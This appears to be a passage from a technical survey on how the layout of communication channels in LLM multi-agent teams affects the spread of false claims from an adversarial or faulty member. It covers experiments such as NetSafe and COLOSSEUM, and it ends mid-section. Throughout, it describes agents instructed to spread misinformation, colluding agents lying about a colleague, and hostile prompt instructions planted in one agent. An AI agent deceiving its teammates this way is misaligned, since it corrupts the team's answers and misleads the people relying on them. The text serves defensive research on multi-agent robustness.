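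$$a=\tfrac12\cdot\frac{1+b}{2},\qquad b=\tfrac12\cdot\frac{a+c}{2},\qquad c=\tfrac12\,b.$$

Substituting the third equation into the second gives $b=\tfrac{2}{7}a$, and substituting that into the first gives $a=\tfrac{7}{26}$, or about 0.27. Then $b$ is about 0.08 and $c$ about 0.04. The average over the five honest members is 0.15, compared with 0.17 for every member of the complete graph. Sparsity here redistributes the harm more than it reduces it. Compared with the complete graph, the adversary's neighbours shift much further, and the other three honest members shift less than half as far.

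The averages are close because the adversary gets the same total attention in both graphs. In the ring, two members each give it half of their peer attention, while in the complete graph, five members each give it a fifth. The total is 1 in both cases, as it is in any graph where all members have the same number of neighbours and divide their attention equally among them.

Adding up the honest members' equations shows what is left to differ. Each honest opinion also receives a total attention of 1, but part of that attention belongs to the adversary, which ignores it. If $S$ is the sum of the honest members' settled opinions and $\bar a$ is the average opinion of the adversary's neighbours, then

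$$S=\psi\,(1+S-\bar a),\qquad\text{so}\qquad S=\frac{\psi}{1-\psi}\,(1-\bar a).$$

With $\psi$ = 0.5, the sum is 0.73 in the ring and 0.83 in the complete graph. The ring has a small advantage because it concentrates the adversary's influence on two members that have already moved towards the adversary, so more of that influence has little effect. The advantage stays small at other values of $\psi$. When $\psi$ is 0.8, the average pull is 0.38 in the ring and 0.44 in the complete graph. When $\psi$ is 0.95, it is 0.73 in the ring and 0.79 in the complete graph.

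The way the harm is distributed matters more once opinions become answers. Suppose all honest members start with the same belief in the false answer and switch to it when that belief passes 50%. The number that switch then depends on how uncertain they were at the start:

| Starting belief in the false answer | Members that switch, ring of six | Members that switch, complete graph of six |
|---|---|---|
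| Below 32% | 0 | 0 |
| 32% to 40% | 2 | 0 |
| 40% to 46% | 2 | 5 |
| 46% to 48% | 4 | 5 |
| 48% to 50% | 5 | 5 |

Neither the complete graph nor the ring is safer on all questions. On fairly easy ones, all the other agents in the complete graph keep the right answer, while in the ring the adversary's two neighbours switch to the false one. On harder questions, all the other agents in the complete graph switch at once, but in the ring still only the two neighbours do. Those two and the adversary cast three of the six votes, so the vote in the ring is a tie.

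### Five graphs with one attacker

In *NetSafe*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared five communication graphs, each connecting six GPT-4o mini agents, one of which was instructed to spread misinformation. The agents answered alone and then revised their answers, for ten turns in total. Their tasks were 153 true-or-false factual statements, 127 multiple-choice commonsense questions and 113 mathematical word problems. The researchers averaged the accuracy of the five honest agents over three runs.

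The worst result came from what the paper calls a "star graph", but its measurements indicate a wheel, which is a hub surrounded by a ring, with the attacker at the hub. The paper counts this graph as highly connected, whereas a plain star is one of the sparsest graphs possible. With six members, a wheel has ten of the fifteen possible channels and a plain star has five. The paper reports an efficiency (the average of one divided by the distance between each pair of members) of 0.833, which matches the wheel exactly, while a plain star has an efficiency of 0.667. The attacker's reported centrality score of 0.544 also fits the hub of a wheel, since the hub of a plain star would score 0.707. The centrality scores for the other graphs place the attacker at one end of the chain and at the top of the tree.

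The table gives accuracy in percent. The pull is calculated from the Friedkin-Johnsen equations, with equal attention.

| Graph and attacker's place | Channels, of 15 | Pull at ψ = 0.5 | Facts, first to last turn | Commonsense, last turn | Mathematics, last turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain, at one end | 5 | 0.07 | 93.46 to 84.18 | 65.35 | 83.72 |
| Ring | 6 | 0.15 | 93.86 to 78.17 | 61.42 | 83.89 |
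| Tree, at the top | 5 | 0.17 | 93.86 to 75.03 | 57.48 | 83.01 |
| Complete graph | 15 | 0.17 | 94.12 to 80.39 | 58.27 | 85.84 |
| Wheel, at the hub | 10 | 0.25 | 95.03 to 66.80 | 53.54 | 84.78 |

In the wheel, accuracy on facts fell from 95.03% to 66.80%, a drop of 28 percentage points. The paper's abstract reports the drop as 29.7%, relative to the starting accuracy.

Yu and colleagues conclude that highly connected graphs are more vulnerable, but their results support this only weakly. The chain and the tree have the same number of channels, yet their final accuracy on facts differs by nine points. The complete graph has the most channels, but its final accuracy was higher than that of the ring, the tree and the wheel on facts, and the highest of all in mathematics.

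The attacker's centrality explains the results much better. It is lowest at the end of the chain, equal in the ring and the complete graph, higher at the top of the tree and highest at the hub of the wheel. Final accuracy on facts and on commonsense questions falls in exactly that order. The paper reports rank correlations of −0.90 between centrality and accuracy on both sets, as one would expect if a more central attacker does more damage. However, it treats the negative sign as evidence that centrality is a poor guide to safety. In mathematics there was no such pattern, and all five graphs finished within three points of each other.

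The calculated pulls also put the chain first and the wheel last, but they separate the ring, the tree and the complete graph much less clearly. The complete graph did slightly better than the ring on facts and mathematics, where the members' opening answers were 94% and 87% correct, and slightly worse on commonsense questions, where they were 64% correct. This matches the switching table, where the complete graph is safer on easy questions and the ring on hard ones. But the differences are only two or three points, and the paper reports a variance of around 0.001 across runs. If that is for accuracy on a 0-to-1 scale, the standard deviation is about three points, so the match could be due to chance, although the wheel's losses on facts are far too large to be explained that way.

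A member's distance from the attacker noticeably affected its accuracy. The agent at the far end of the chain was about ten points less accurate when the chain was closed into a ring, which put it next to the attacker. According to one heading in the 2024 paper, a *smaller* average distance to the attacker is safer. This is probably a slip, since it contradicts both the abstract and the comparison that follows the heading.

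The attacker in these experiments often gave the correct answer despite its instructions. In the chain, the ring and the wheel, its own accuracy on facts rose by an average of 36 points in the second turn and then settled at around 50%. An attacker that kept giving false answers would probably have done more damage, so the accuracy figures are a poor guide to the worst case.

The published version of *NetSafe* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) keeps the conclusion about highly connected systems and extends it to larger systems. The evidence on connectivity in the 2024 version points to a narrower warning that extra channels are dangerous when they connect to the attacker.

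### Claims that members refuse to repeat

Misinformation spread much further than the other two kinds of content that Yu and colleagues tested. In one experiment, the attacker defended stereotypes, and the other agents had to recognise each statement as biased. Their average accuracy was at least 99.6% in every graph. They also partly corrected the attacker, especially when the graph had more channels. The attacker's accuracy rose from 4.7% to 22.8% in the complete graph but never passed 10.9% in the tree.

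To test how harmful content spreads, the researchers used GPT-3.5 Turbo and put five attackers and one honest member in a complete graph. An automated filter gave the attackers' messages an average harm score of 0.920 and the honest member's 0.097. The researchers attribute the honest member's low score to the safety training that each model had received. Such training gives an agent a reason to reject a slur or a dangerous instruction whoever sends it, but it doesn't equip the agent to judge whether a plausible statement about history is true.

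$\psi$ was close to zero for bias and harmful content, and when $\psi$ is near zero, the graph has little effect on how far content spreads. A designer therefore can't use tests with biased or harmful content to show that a graph limits the spread of false claims.

### A few heavily connected members

The graphs ranked in a similar order with more recent models. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Jamshidi, 2026) tested six agents running on GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max over five rounds, using 1,317 factual questions, while an adversary injected false claims. It compared a ring, a complete graph and a scale-free graph, in which a few members have many channels and most have few. The figures below are for teams without any defence.

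| Graph | Accuracy | Share of claims that were false | Reproduction number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 0.842 | 0.091 | 0.86 |
| Complete graph | 0.808 | 0.126 | 1.13 |
| Scale-free graph | 0.795 | 0.139 | 1.21 |

The reproduction number comes from epidemiology, where a disease spreads if each case causes more than one new case. Jamshidi calculates it by adding the probabilities that an average member adopts a false claim from each of its neighbours. He interprets this to mean that claims die out in the ring and keep spreading in the other two graphs.

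Because the number is a sum over channels, dividing it by the channels per member gives the average probability per channel. If members hear two neighbours in the ring and five in the complete graph, that average is 0.43 in the ring and 0.23 in the complete graph. Each neighbour was about half as persuasive in the complete graph, where members had more neighbours to compare it with. The complete graph still had the higher total because it had two and a half times as many channels per member.

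These results are weak evidence, though, because the numbers in the paper are inconsistent. The paper defines amplification as the share of false claims in the last round divided by the share in the first. For an attack by one compromised agent, the share rises from 0.082 to 0.146, which gives 1.78, but the reported amplification is 1.28. "Cascade size", the measure of how far a false claim spreads, reaches 7.6 in a team of six, so it can't be a count of members. One model is listed as Qwen3.8-Max in one table and Qwen2.5-7B in another. The paper also doesn't say where the compromised agents sat in the scale-free graph, which matters a great deal if the attacker's centrality drives the damage. The ranking agrees with the wheel result in *NetSafe*, but there is little reason to trust the sizes of the differences.

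### One shared lie or several separate ones

Colluding adversaries can make a claim look independently confirmed. *COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) studied this with GPT-4.1 mini agents that scheduled meetings together. In one experiment, several adversaries repeated the same false claim about one honest agent, such as that it was travelling all week and couldn't attend. The researchers varied the number of adversaries in complete graphs, chains, stars and three kinds of random graph, and measured how many agents came to believe the claim.

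Belief rose roughly in a straight line with the number of adversaries on most of the graphs. The averaging equations predict something similar if the agents are fairly independent. With $k$ adversaries in a complete graph, honest members give them a combined attention of $kw$, so the pull becomes

$$p=\frac{\psi k w}{1-\psi(1-kw)}.$$

In a team of six with $\psi$ = 0.2, the pull rises almost linearly with the number of adversaries, from 0.05 with one to 0.09 with two, 0.13 with three and 0.17 with four. With $\psi$ = 0.5, it rises from 0.17 to 0.29, 0.38 and 0.44, so each new adversary adds less than the one before.

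The false claim distorted the agents' beliefs more than it worsened the final schedule. An agent can wrongly believe that a colleague is away and still choose a reasonable time for most meetings.

In a second experiment, each adversary told a different lie about a different agent. Schedules got worse because more agents were the subject of a false claim, but belief in the claims often stayed low in the complete graph and the star. No two agents in these graphs are more than two steps apart, which Nakamura and colleagues say let honest agents check a claim with others nearby and reject it. The agent that was supposedly travelling is an especially good source, since it knows its own calendar.

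This second experiment is closer to the problem of a single deviant member, because each lie had only one source. It counts against the rule that fewer channels are safer. When one member can refute a claim with certainty, a direct channel to that member is valuable, whereas in a chain the refutation may take several rounds to arrive. The paper recommends preserving channels that let members cross-check each other. That advice depends on someone having the facts. In a general-knowledge quiz, the honest members may all be equally unsure, so hearing from more of them helps less.

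### Why random failures favour more channels

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ResMAS*, reached the opposite conclusion from *NetSafe*: resilience generally increased with the number of channels, as well as with the number of agents. They built 30 random graphs of different sizes and densities and had the agents find valid chess moves. In every round, each agent had a probability $p$ of giving a random answer instead of its own. The agents gave an opening answer, revised it twice and then took a majority vote. If $F(p)$ is the team's accuracy at error rate $p$, its resilience is

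$$R=\frac{1}{F(0)}\int_0^1 F(p)\,dp,$$

which is the average accuracy across all error rates as a share of the accuracy without errors.

Unlike an adversary's claims, these failures are independent, so two failing agents rarely give the same wrong answer. They are also temporary, so an agent that fails in one round may work normally in the next. Extra channels are very effective against such errors. Suppose each of ten agents fails with probability 0.4 and is otherwise right, and a member trusts any answer it hears from at least two neighbours. In a ring, both neighbours have to be working, which happens 36% of the time. In a complete graph, at least two of the nine peers have to be working, which happens 99.6% of the time.

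The averaging equations show the same contrast. If a member hears $d$ neighbours with independent errors, the variance of their average is $1/d$ of the variance of a single neighbour. Moving from a ring of six to a complete graph therefore cuts this fraction from a half to a fifth. A stubborn adversary's claim doesn't average out, because it pushes in the same direction every round, and its total share of attention stays the same, as the ring calculation showed. More channels should therefore help a lot against random errors but little against a lone persuader who is no more central than anyone else.

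This explains most of the apparent conflict. The dense graph that did badly in *NetSafe* was the wheel, where the attacker had more channels than any honest member. In the complete graph, where the attacker had as many channels as everyone else, the team did about as well as in the ring. Deliberate persuasion removes the benefit of density against random errors and makes an uneven distribution of channels harmful, but it doesn't by itself make density harmful.

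The explanation is untested, because neither paper ran both kinds of failure on the same graphs, and the experiments differed in other ways too. Zhou and colleagues scored a majority vote after two revisions, while *NetSafe* scored individual members after many more. A majority vote can still be correct when a few members are wrong, whereas every wrong member lowers an average. The resilience measure also includes error rates at which most or all of the agents fail, and results at those rates are weak evidence about a team with one bad member.

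The benefit of extra channels was also small once Zhou and colleagues had optimised the graphs and prompts. Their agents ran on Qwen2.5-32B, a model from 2024. These are the resilience scores for ten agents:

| Task | 10 channels | 20 channels | 30 channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 0.813 | 0.807 | 0.806 |
| Multiple-choice questions (MMLU-Pro) | 0.766 | 0.808 | 0.780 |
| Chess moves | 0.798 | 0.822 | 0.814 |

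Each channel here carries messages one way, so a complete graph of ten agents would have 90 channels. Members of the optimised teams heard from an average of one to three peers, and going from two to three didn't help on any task. These results therefore don't test whether a complete graph would be more resilient than a moderately sparse one. For ten agents and ten channels on the mathematics task, the optimiser produced a graph in which every member had the same number of connections. A competing method connected several members to a single centre and scored much lower, but it also left the agents' prompts unoptimised.

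A single faulty member can resemble either case. If its errors vary from round to round, for example because its connection garbles some messages, its neighbours can average them out and more channels will help. If it has misread a document and repeats the same mistake every round, it influences the others like a stubborn adversary, though perhaps less persuasively. More channels would then help only if they connected the others to a member that had read the document correctly.

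## What sparse communication costs in reasoning

A channel that carries a false claim to a member also carries corrections, so removing it blocks both. Suppose two honest members are equally accurate, and let $u$ be the probability that the receiver is wrong while the sender is right. The opposite case, in which the receiver is right and the sender wrong, then has the same probability. If the receiver accepts a correction with probability $c$ and an error with probability $e$, one message changes the receiver's accuracy by

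$$\Delta = uc-ue = u(c-e).$$

Two members that are each right 80% of the time and err independently have $u$ = 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. With $c$ = 0.6 and $e$ = 0.3, the channel adds 4.8 percentage points to the receiver's accuracy. It adds nothing if the receiver accepts errors as readily as corrections, or if both members always make the same mistakes, which makes $u$ zero. The designer doesn't know in advance which channels are honest, and a channel from an adversary that is always wrong lowers the same receiver's accuracy by 0.8 × 0.3, or 24 points, which is as much as five honest channels would add if their effects were additive.

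### Facts that only one member has

The formula assumes that some agent starts with the right answer. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) uses tasks in which no agent's own facts point to the correct option. Each agent receives some facts that all the agents share and some that only it has. A single agent with all the facts can solve the task. The agents don't know whether their information differs from the others', so a member can't tell that it holds a fact the others are missing.

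Removing channels harms reasoning because a fact then has to pass through members that may leave it out of their messages. Suppose each member repeats a neighbour's fact 80% of the time. In a complete graph, the fact reaches everyone directly. In a ring of six, it can reach the member opposite by either side, but two members in a row must repeat it. That happens 64% of the time on each side, so the fact arrives by at least one side 87% of the time. In a chain of six, four members must repeat the fact for it to get from one end to the other, which happens 41% of the time.

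Extra neighbours help much less when their evidence is correlated. In *Social Circuits behind Multi-agent Echo Chambers* (2026), Gemma-3-4B agents with correlated evidence corrected 17.83% of errors in teams of three and 7.50% in teams of five.

### Six members at four densities

The best-known evidence that sparse debate does not harm reasoning comes from Li and colleagues, who tested GPT-3.5, Mistral 7B and GPT-4o, all now old models. Six copies of a model debated in fixed graphs where every member had five, four, three or two neighbours, and then took a majority vote. The researchers generated the opening answers once and reused them in every graph to reduce chance differences.

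The table shows accuracy in percent. In the last four rows, accuracy means agreement with human judgments of which of two replies was more helpful or more harmless. The final column shows how much the ring reduced input tokens, the units of text that a model reads and providers charge for.

| Task and model | 5 neighbours (complete) | 4 | 3 | 2 (ring) | Tokens saved by the ring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
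| Algebra (MATH), GPT-3.5 | 64.0 | 67.5 | 63.0 | 66.0 | 41.5% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K), GPT-3.5 | 84.5 | 83.5 | 86.5 | 84.5 | 43.6% |
| Mathematics with images (MathVista), GPT-4o | 58.2 | 57.8 | 55.4 | 59.4 | 33.1% |
| Helpfulness, GPT-3.5 | 58.5 | 59.0 | 57.0 | 59.0 | 50.0% |
| Helpfulness, Mistral 7B | 65.5 | 65.6 | 64.6 | 66.6 | 53.5% |
| Harmlessness, GPT-3.5 | 67.5 | 67.0 | 67.5 | 68.5 | 53.3% |
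| Harmlessness, Mistral 7B | 60.7 | 62.2 | 60.4 | 61.7 | 52.2% |

The ring matched or beat the complete graph's accuracy in all seven rows. But teams with three neighbours per member did worse than the complete graph in five of them, so accuracy didn't rise steadily as the number of channels fell. The safer reading is that density had little effect on accuracy in these tasks but greatly affected cost.

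Li and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that extra answers help on easy questions and mislead on hard ones. They showed a model two to five prepared solutions to each of three GSM8K questions, varied the share that were correct, and ran each question 100 times. More solutions raised the chance of a right answer when most were correct and lowered it sharply when most were wrong. Majority voting works the same way. If each answer is right 65% of the time, independently of the others, a majority of three is right 72% of the time and a majority of five 76%. If each is right 35% of the time, those figures fall to 28% and 24%.

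The other explanation is that sparse teams took more rounds to agree. Once all members gave the same answer, they almost never changed it, so the extra rounds gave them more time to correct a mistake first, although a stubborn adversary would have those rounds too.

No agent in these debates was trying to mislead the others, so the results show how much sparse communication harms reasoning in a cooperative team, but not how much it protects a team under attack. Each GPT test also used only 100 questions, so a two-point difference is about two questions. Average accuracy also doesn't capture all of the harm. *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration* found that on hard benchmarks, many agents that were right on their own became wrong after communicating, even in graphs whose average accuracy stayed the same.

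With newer models, the choice of communication graph has less room to affect scores on easier tests. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Complex Topology Control?*, ran eight copies of GPT-5.6 Luna in a ring and got 98% on GSM8K, so another graph could have raised the score by at most two points. The same ring scored 54% on GPQA Diamond, a much harder set of science questions. They did not run a complete graph for comparison.

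### Teams in which the ring did worse

Gou and Liu (2026), in *Dynamic Trust-Aware Sparse Communication Topology for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Consensus*, found a small but consistent loss with the same number of members and the same older model, GPT-3.5. They used 300 questions from each of three tests and allowed up to three rounds. Their own system, DySCo, also gives each member two neighbours but chooses them again each round.

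| Test | Vote without discussion | Ring | Complete graph | DySCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 78.5 | 80.1 | 82.0 | 84.3 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 72.4 | 74.3 | 76.8 | 78.5 |
| StrategyQA (commonsense) | 80.2 | 82.0 | 83.5 | 85.4 |
| Thousands of tokens per GSM8K question | 2.5 | 4.2 | 14.8 | 4.5 |

Discussion in a complete graph raised accuracy by 3.3 to 4.4 points over a plain vote, and discussion in a ring kept about half of that gain. A ring of six agents has 40% of the complete graph's channels but used only 28% of its tokens, so the agents in the ring probably also sent shorter messages or stopped earlier. Shorter messages or earlier stopping may also explain some of the ring's lost accuracy.

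Two other papers found losses. *Group Perspective Matters* (2026) ran six agents, built from three small models, for six rounds and found that fixed sparse graphs used fewer tokens but usually lowered accuracy. In *Social Circuits behind Multi-agent Echo Chambers*, three Qwen3-8B agents reached 73.25% accuracy in a complete graph, 69.00% in a star and 67.17% in a ring. A two-way ring of three agents would be a complete graph, so each agent in this ring presumably heard only one other. Going from two neighbours to one may reduce accuracy more than going from five to two. *Group Perspective Matters* and Gou and Liu's paper both used fixed sparse debate as a baseline for a new method, so the researchers had little reason to tune the baseline.

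DySCo's results suggest that a ring loses accuracy because it fixes who hears whom, rather than because two neighbours are too few. In DySCo, each member hears the two senders that score highest on track record, stated confidence, disagreement with the member's own answer, relevance to the task and the resources needed to read them. Picking two neighbours at random did no better than the ring. Choosing by track record alone came close to the complete graph, at 81.8% on GSM8K. Removing the disagreement score from the full system lowered its accuracy from 84.3% to 82.1%, which fits the formula above, since a member can only learn from a neighbour that gives a different answer.

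With only one chosen neighbour per member, DySCo averaged 81.4% over the three tests, compared with 80.8% for the complete graph. A second neighbour raised the average to 82.7%, and a third raised it only to 83.0%. DySCo also has a checker or judge model score each member's reasoning and gives trusted members more weight in the final vote, so we can't tell from the table how much of the gain comes from choosing neighbours. None of the members was an adversary. Gou and Liu warn that a member that is confident or lucky in early rounds can attract most of the later attention.

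### Planting right and wrong answers in the same teams

A team's accuracy depends on both the corrections and the errors that its communication graph lets through. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured the two separately in *Understanding the Information Propagation Effects of Communication Topologies in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*. Six GPT-3.5 agents with different roles answered general-knowledge questions from the MMLU benchmark. The researchers then forced one agent to give a wrong answer on 500 questions that the team had answered correctly, and gave one agent the right answer on 500 that the team had answered wrongly. Each time, they checked whether the team's final answer changed. They repeated this for graphs ranging from fully connected to a chain, adding or removing channels at random.

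Their measure averages over the $N$ agents:

$$T=\frac1N\sum_i\frac{F_i}{\sqrt{d_i}},$$

where $F_i$ is 1 if changing agent $i$'s output flips the correctness of the final answer, and $d_i$ is the agent's number of channels. For planted errors, $T$ was up to 19% lower in the chain than in the full graph. For planted right answers, it was 10.5% higher in the full graph than in the chain.

These percentages understate the difference, because dividing by $\sqrt{d_i}$ gives less weight to well-connected agents. The weight averages 0.45 in a full graph of six agents and 0.80 in a chain. If both percentages are relative and flips are spread evenly over the agents, a planted answer changed the full graph's verdict about twice as often as the chain's, whether the answer was right or wrong.

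Without planted answers, teams were most accurate at moderate densities. Shen and colleagues explain that these graphs still pass on most good answers while stopping many errors. They recommend many channels around accurate agents and few around error-prone ones, but a designer must first find out which agents are accurate.

Their later comparison with GPT-4o supports intermediate density less strongly. On MMLU, a random graph scored 84.31%, a chain 83.01% and a complete graph 82.35%. The random graph beat the complete graph by only three of the 153 questions. Du and colleagues' debate procedure, in which all members also read each other's responses, scored 84.96%. The order in which members speak and the way the team combines their answers may therefore matter as much as density. In a larger test with 1,000 questions and nine GPT-3.5 agents, the chain scored 65.07% and the complete graph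 62.71%, and the chain cost about half as much.

The chain had resisted planted errors best, but simple graphs such as chains and trees lost up to 11.8% of their accuracy when one agent's prompt contained hostile instructions. This may be because honest answers from one side of a chain can reach the other only through the compromised agent.

### A reliability target and a limit on spread

If members need enough neighbours to correct them but not so many that errors multiply, there may be no communication graph that meets both conditions. In *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026) work out when such a graph exists.

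For reliability, they assume that each member takes a single majority vote over its own answer and its neighbours', that every answer is right with probability $p$, and that errors are independent. A target accuracy then fixes a minimum number of neighbours, $k_\star$. For spread, they use a reproduction number, here the number of others that an average member convinces while it repeats a false claim. If every member has $k$ neighbours, it is

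$$R=q\tau k,$$

where $\tau$ is the expected number of times the claim gets across one channel before the sender drops it, and $q$ is the probability that a member exposed to it adopts it. A graph meets both demands, with $R$ below 1, when

$$k_\star\le k<\frac{1}{q\tau}.$$

In their example, 32 members are each right 65% of the time and the target is 90%, which takes at least 16 neighbours per member. With $\tau$ = 0.12, the result depends on how readily members adopt a claim:

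| Probability of adopting the claim, q | R stays below 1 if k is below | Neighbours that meet both demands |
|---|---|---|
| 1/6 | 50 | 16 to 31 |
| 1/3 | 25 | 16 to 24 |
| 2/3 | 12.5 | none |

For uneven graphs, Niu and colleagues replace $k$ with the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of channels, which is never smaller than the average number of neighbours. So if there is a graph in which every member has exactly $k_\star$ neighbours, it has the lowest $R$ of any graph that meets the reliability target. Giving a few members extra channels raises the spread without helping the member that has the fewest.

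A false claim can spread even when $R$ is below 1. In the simulations with $q$ = 1/3 and 16 neighbours, $R$ was 0.64, but a false claim still reached at least seven of the 32 members in 4.6% of runs. With 30 neighbours, $R$ was 1.20 and this happened in 19.6% of runs. The calculation also overstates how much voting improves reliability, because copies of one model share many of their errors.

### Comparing graphs on an equal budget

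So far, each new channel has given the sender additional influence. Niu and colleagues also consider a sender with a fixed total influence $b$, divided equally among its channels. Each channel then carries $b/k$, and

$$R=q\cdot\frac{b}{k}\cdot k=qb.$$

The number of neighbours each member has does not affect the chance that a new error starts to multiply. A proof extends this result to uneven graphs, as long as every member can send to someone and all are equally likely to adopt the claim. That chance is therefore the same in a complete graph as in a ring, although how far the error eventually spreads may still differ.

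Real teams probably fall somewhere between the two cases. Software usually copies a message in full to every recipient with no extra work by the sender, but Jamshidi's figures offer weak evidence that each copy persuades less in a denser graph. Equal token use also doesn't guarantee equal influence, because a message half as long may be just as persuasive.

Niu and colleagues tested the case where each channel has fixed influence, using six copies of grok-4.3 and 36 invented questions. Each member had a private source with a stated reliability between 0.74 and 0.90, and reports from other members had a stated reliability of 0.80. Software planted a false report at one member. On average, 0.67 neighbours accepted the false report in a ring, 1.33 when each member had four neighbours, and 1.67 in the complete graph. In every graph, a third of the members that received the report accepted it,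 so the increase came entirely from more members receiving it.

The model followed the stated reliabilities in all 420 decisions. It accepted the report only when its own source was rated 0.74 or 0.78, as it was for two of the six members. The experiment therefore tests how a claim spreads through the graph rather than how gullible the model is. In 12 questions that ran to the end, 20% of the other members accepted the false report in the ring, and 33% did in both denser graphs. The rate was the same in those two graphs because the report had already reached everyone who would accept it.

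### Telling members that they cannot hear everyone

Cutting channels can also change how members behave if the prompt mentions the cut. In *Byzantine Cheap Talk* (El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou, 2026), four agents, each running on a different 2024 model, played a game called Stag Hunt. Each agent broadcasts one word and then chooses to hunt a stag or a hare. If all four choose the stag, each gets 10 points. An agent that chooses the hare gets 3 points whatever the others do, and a lone stag hunter gets nothing.

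When the prompt described who could see whose words, all four agents chose the stag in 70% of rounds with full visibility, 5% in a ring and 0% in a star. When the software hid the same words without telling the agents, the figures were 100%, 100% and 80%. None of these games had an adversary. The ring players all chose the stag in every round when a word was hidden without their knowledge, so the missing word can't explain the drop to 5%. El Mir and colleagues conjecture that agents become wary once they know there are players they can't hear.

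But the prompt that described the restriction also asked agents to consider what unseen players might have said and whether it was safe to cooperate. Cooperation was 30 points lower with this style of prompt even when every word was visible, so the wording accounts for some of the effect. The game is also unusually fragile, since a single doubter ruins the result for everyone, and it has no correct answer. Comparisons of graphs for a team that answers questions should use the same prompt throughout, or a loss caused by wording will look like one caused by missing channels.

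### Choosing a density

A designer can turn the trade-off into a procedure.

1. Fix the token budget per question. It has to cover rounds as well as channels, and rounds often offer the larger saving. When Wang and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Luna agents each read two randomly chosen peers, stopping at round 3 instead of round 14 cut the tokens per GPQA question by 77% without lowering accuracy.
2. Set the largest acceptable spread, such as the average number of neighbours that accept a planted false claim, and measure it in graphs of several densities.
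3. Choose the densest graph that stays within both limits.

Taking the densest graph makes sense because the first two steps have already capped the cost and the harm, while the loss from a missing channel is hard to foresee. If tests on the designer's own questions show no gain from the extra channels, the sparser graph is the better choice.

The table combines Li and colleagues' token counts and accuracy on GSM8K with the spread that Niu and colleagues measured. Both sets of figures are for six-member teams. The spread for three neighbours is calculated from the constant one-third acceptance rate.

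| Neighbours per member | Input tokens, compared with complete graph | Accuracy on GSM8K | Neighbours that accept a false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (ring) | 56% | 84.5 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 71% | 86.5 | 1.00 (calculated) |
| 4 | 87% | 83.5 | 1.33 |
| 5 (complete) | 100% | 84.5 | 1.67 |

With a budget of 90% of the complete graph's tokens and a limit of 1.5 on the spread, the choice is four neighbours. Cutting the budget to 75% reduces that number to three. If the budget stays at 90% but the limit drops to 0.8, only the ring qualifies. The columns come from different models and different questions, so they illustrate the method but aren't a basis for recommending a density.

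When even the sparsest workable graph exceeds the limit, the designer has to make members harder to convince. If checking claims halved the acceptance rate from a third to a sixth, the spread with four neighbours would be 0.67. A team previously restricted to a ring by the limit of 0.8 could then double its channels.

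## Hubs, hierarchies and chains: where the bad member sits

A star and a chain of six members have the same number of channels, so a designer who has chosen a density still has to decide how to arrange the channels and which position each member takes. Two experiments produced seemingly contradictory results about hierarchies, but they differed mainly in where they placed the bad member. Huang and colleagues placed a faulty member below the centre and found that hierarchical teams, in which one member oversees others, suffered least. These teams lost 5.5 points, while flat teams lost 10.5 and linear teams 23.7. Abedini and colleagues found that the most vulnerable team they tested was a star, which is about the simplest hierarchy possible, with an adversary at the hub.

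### Six teams with a faulty worker

Huang and colleagues used two existing systems for each of three team structures. In a linear team, each member passes its work to the next. In a flat team, the members talk back and forth as equals. A hierarchical team mixes one-way and two-way communication, as when two debaters argue and a judge decides.

The teams worked on 164 programming problems, 50 arithmetic questions with hidden traps, 100 ambiguous sentences to translate and 80 comparisons of two chatbots' answers. Two of the systems, Self-collaboration and SPP, did only the programming. Every team ran once on GPT-3.5 and once on GPT-4o, both now old models. The researchers made one member at a time faulty, without telling the others, by either rewriting its instructions or corrupting its messages.

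The last column below shows the programming scores out of 100 for teams running on GPT-3.5, before and after the researchers corrupted the faulty member's messages.

| System | Structure | Members | Faulty member | Member that gives the result | Programming score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT | Linear | 5 | Coder | Tester | 50.0 to 26.8 |
| Self-collaboration | Linear | 3 | Coder | Tester | 76.2 to 40.9 |
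| Camel | Flat | 2 | Assistant | User | 62.2 to 29.3 |
| SPP | Flat | 2 to 5 | Programmer | Assistant | 65.2 to 34.8 |
| MAD | Hierarchical | 3 | Debater | Judge | 62.2 to 53.7 |
| AgentVerse | Hierarchical | 4 | Solver | Critic | 72.6 to 49.4 |

Averaged over the tasks, the structures lost this many points:

| Structure | GPT-3.5, rewritten instructions | GPT-3.5, corrupted messages | GPT-4o, rewritten instructions | GPT-4o, corrupted messages | Average |
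|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | 6.4 | 4.9 | 7.0 | 3.8 | 5.5 |
| Flat | 10.4 | 14.1 | 10.6 | 7.0 | 10.5 |
| Linear | 17.4 | 17.4 | 37.1 | 23.0 | 23.7 |

In their abstract, Huang and colleagues give the averages as percentages, but they are differences between scores.

The hierarchical teams did best in every column, and again when the researchers switched to Llama 3.1 70B. But on that model, flat teams lost more than linear ones when messages were corrupted, 40.2 points against 35.1. The programming scores in the first table show the same reversal, with an average loss of 31.7 points for flat teams and 29.3 for linear ones. So the evidence that flat teams are safer than linear ones is weaker than the averages suggest.

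The hierarchical teams' lead also depends heavily on one system, MAD. It lost 8.5 points on programming, while AgentVerse, the other hierarchical system, lost 23.2, the same as the linear MetaGPT. With only two systems per structure, we can't separate the effect of structure from those of prompts, roles and team size. Camel, for example, has only two agents, so one faulty member is half the team.

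Huang and colleagues attribute the result to a higher-level member that always sees several versions of the answer. In all six systems, however, the faulty member was a worker, so the main comparison tests how well a sound central member limits a faulty worker's influence.

### One attacker in three places

Abedini and colleagues placed one attacker among five honest members and used the same six models and 200 questions as in their test of the opinion equations. They gave the attacker a random wrong answer, presented as its own belief, and told it to defend that answer for ten rounds while rebutting the others.

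The researchers first ran each question without an attacker and kept only those that every honest member finally answered correctly, to exclude mistakes the team would have made anyway. The attack success rate is the share of honest members' answers to these questions that started right and ended wrong when the attacker was present. The averages cover all the models, both sets of questions and four settings for how stubborn and persuasive the honest members were.

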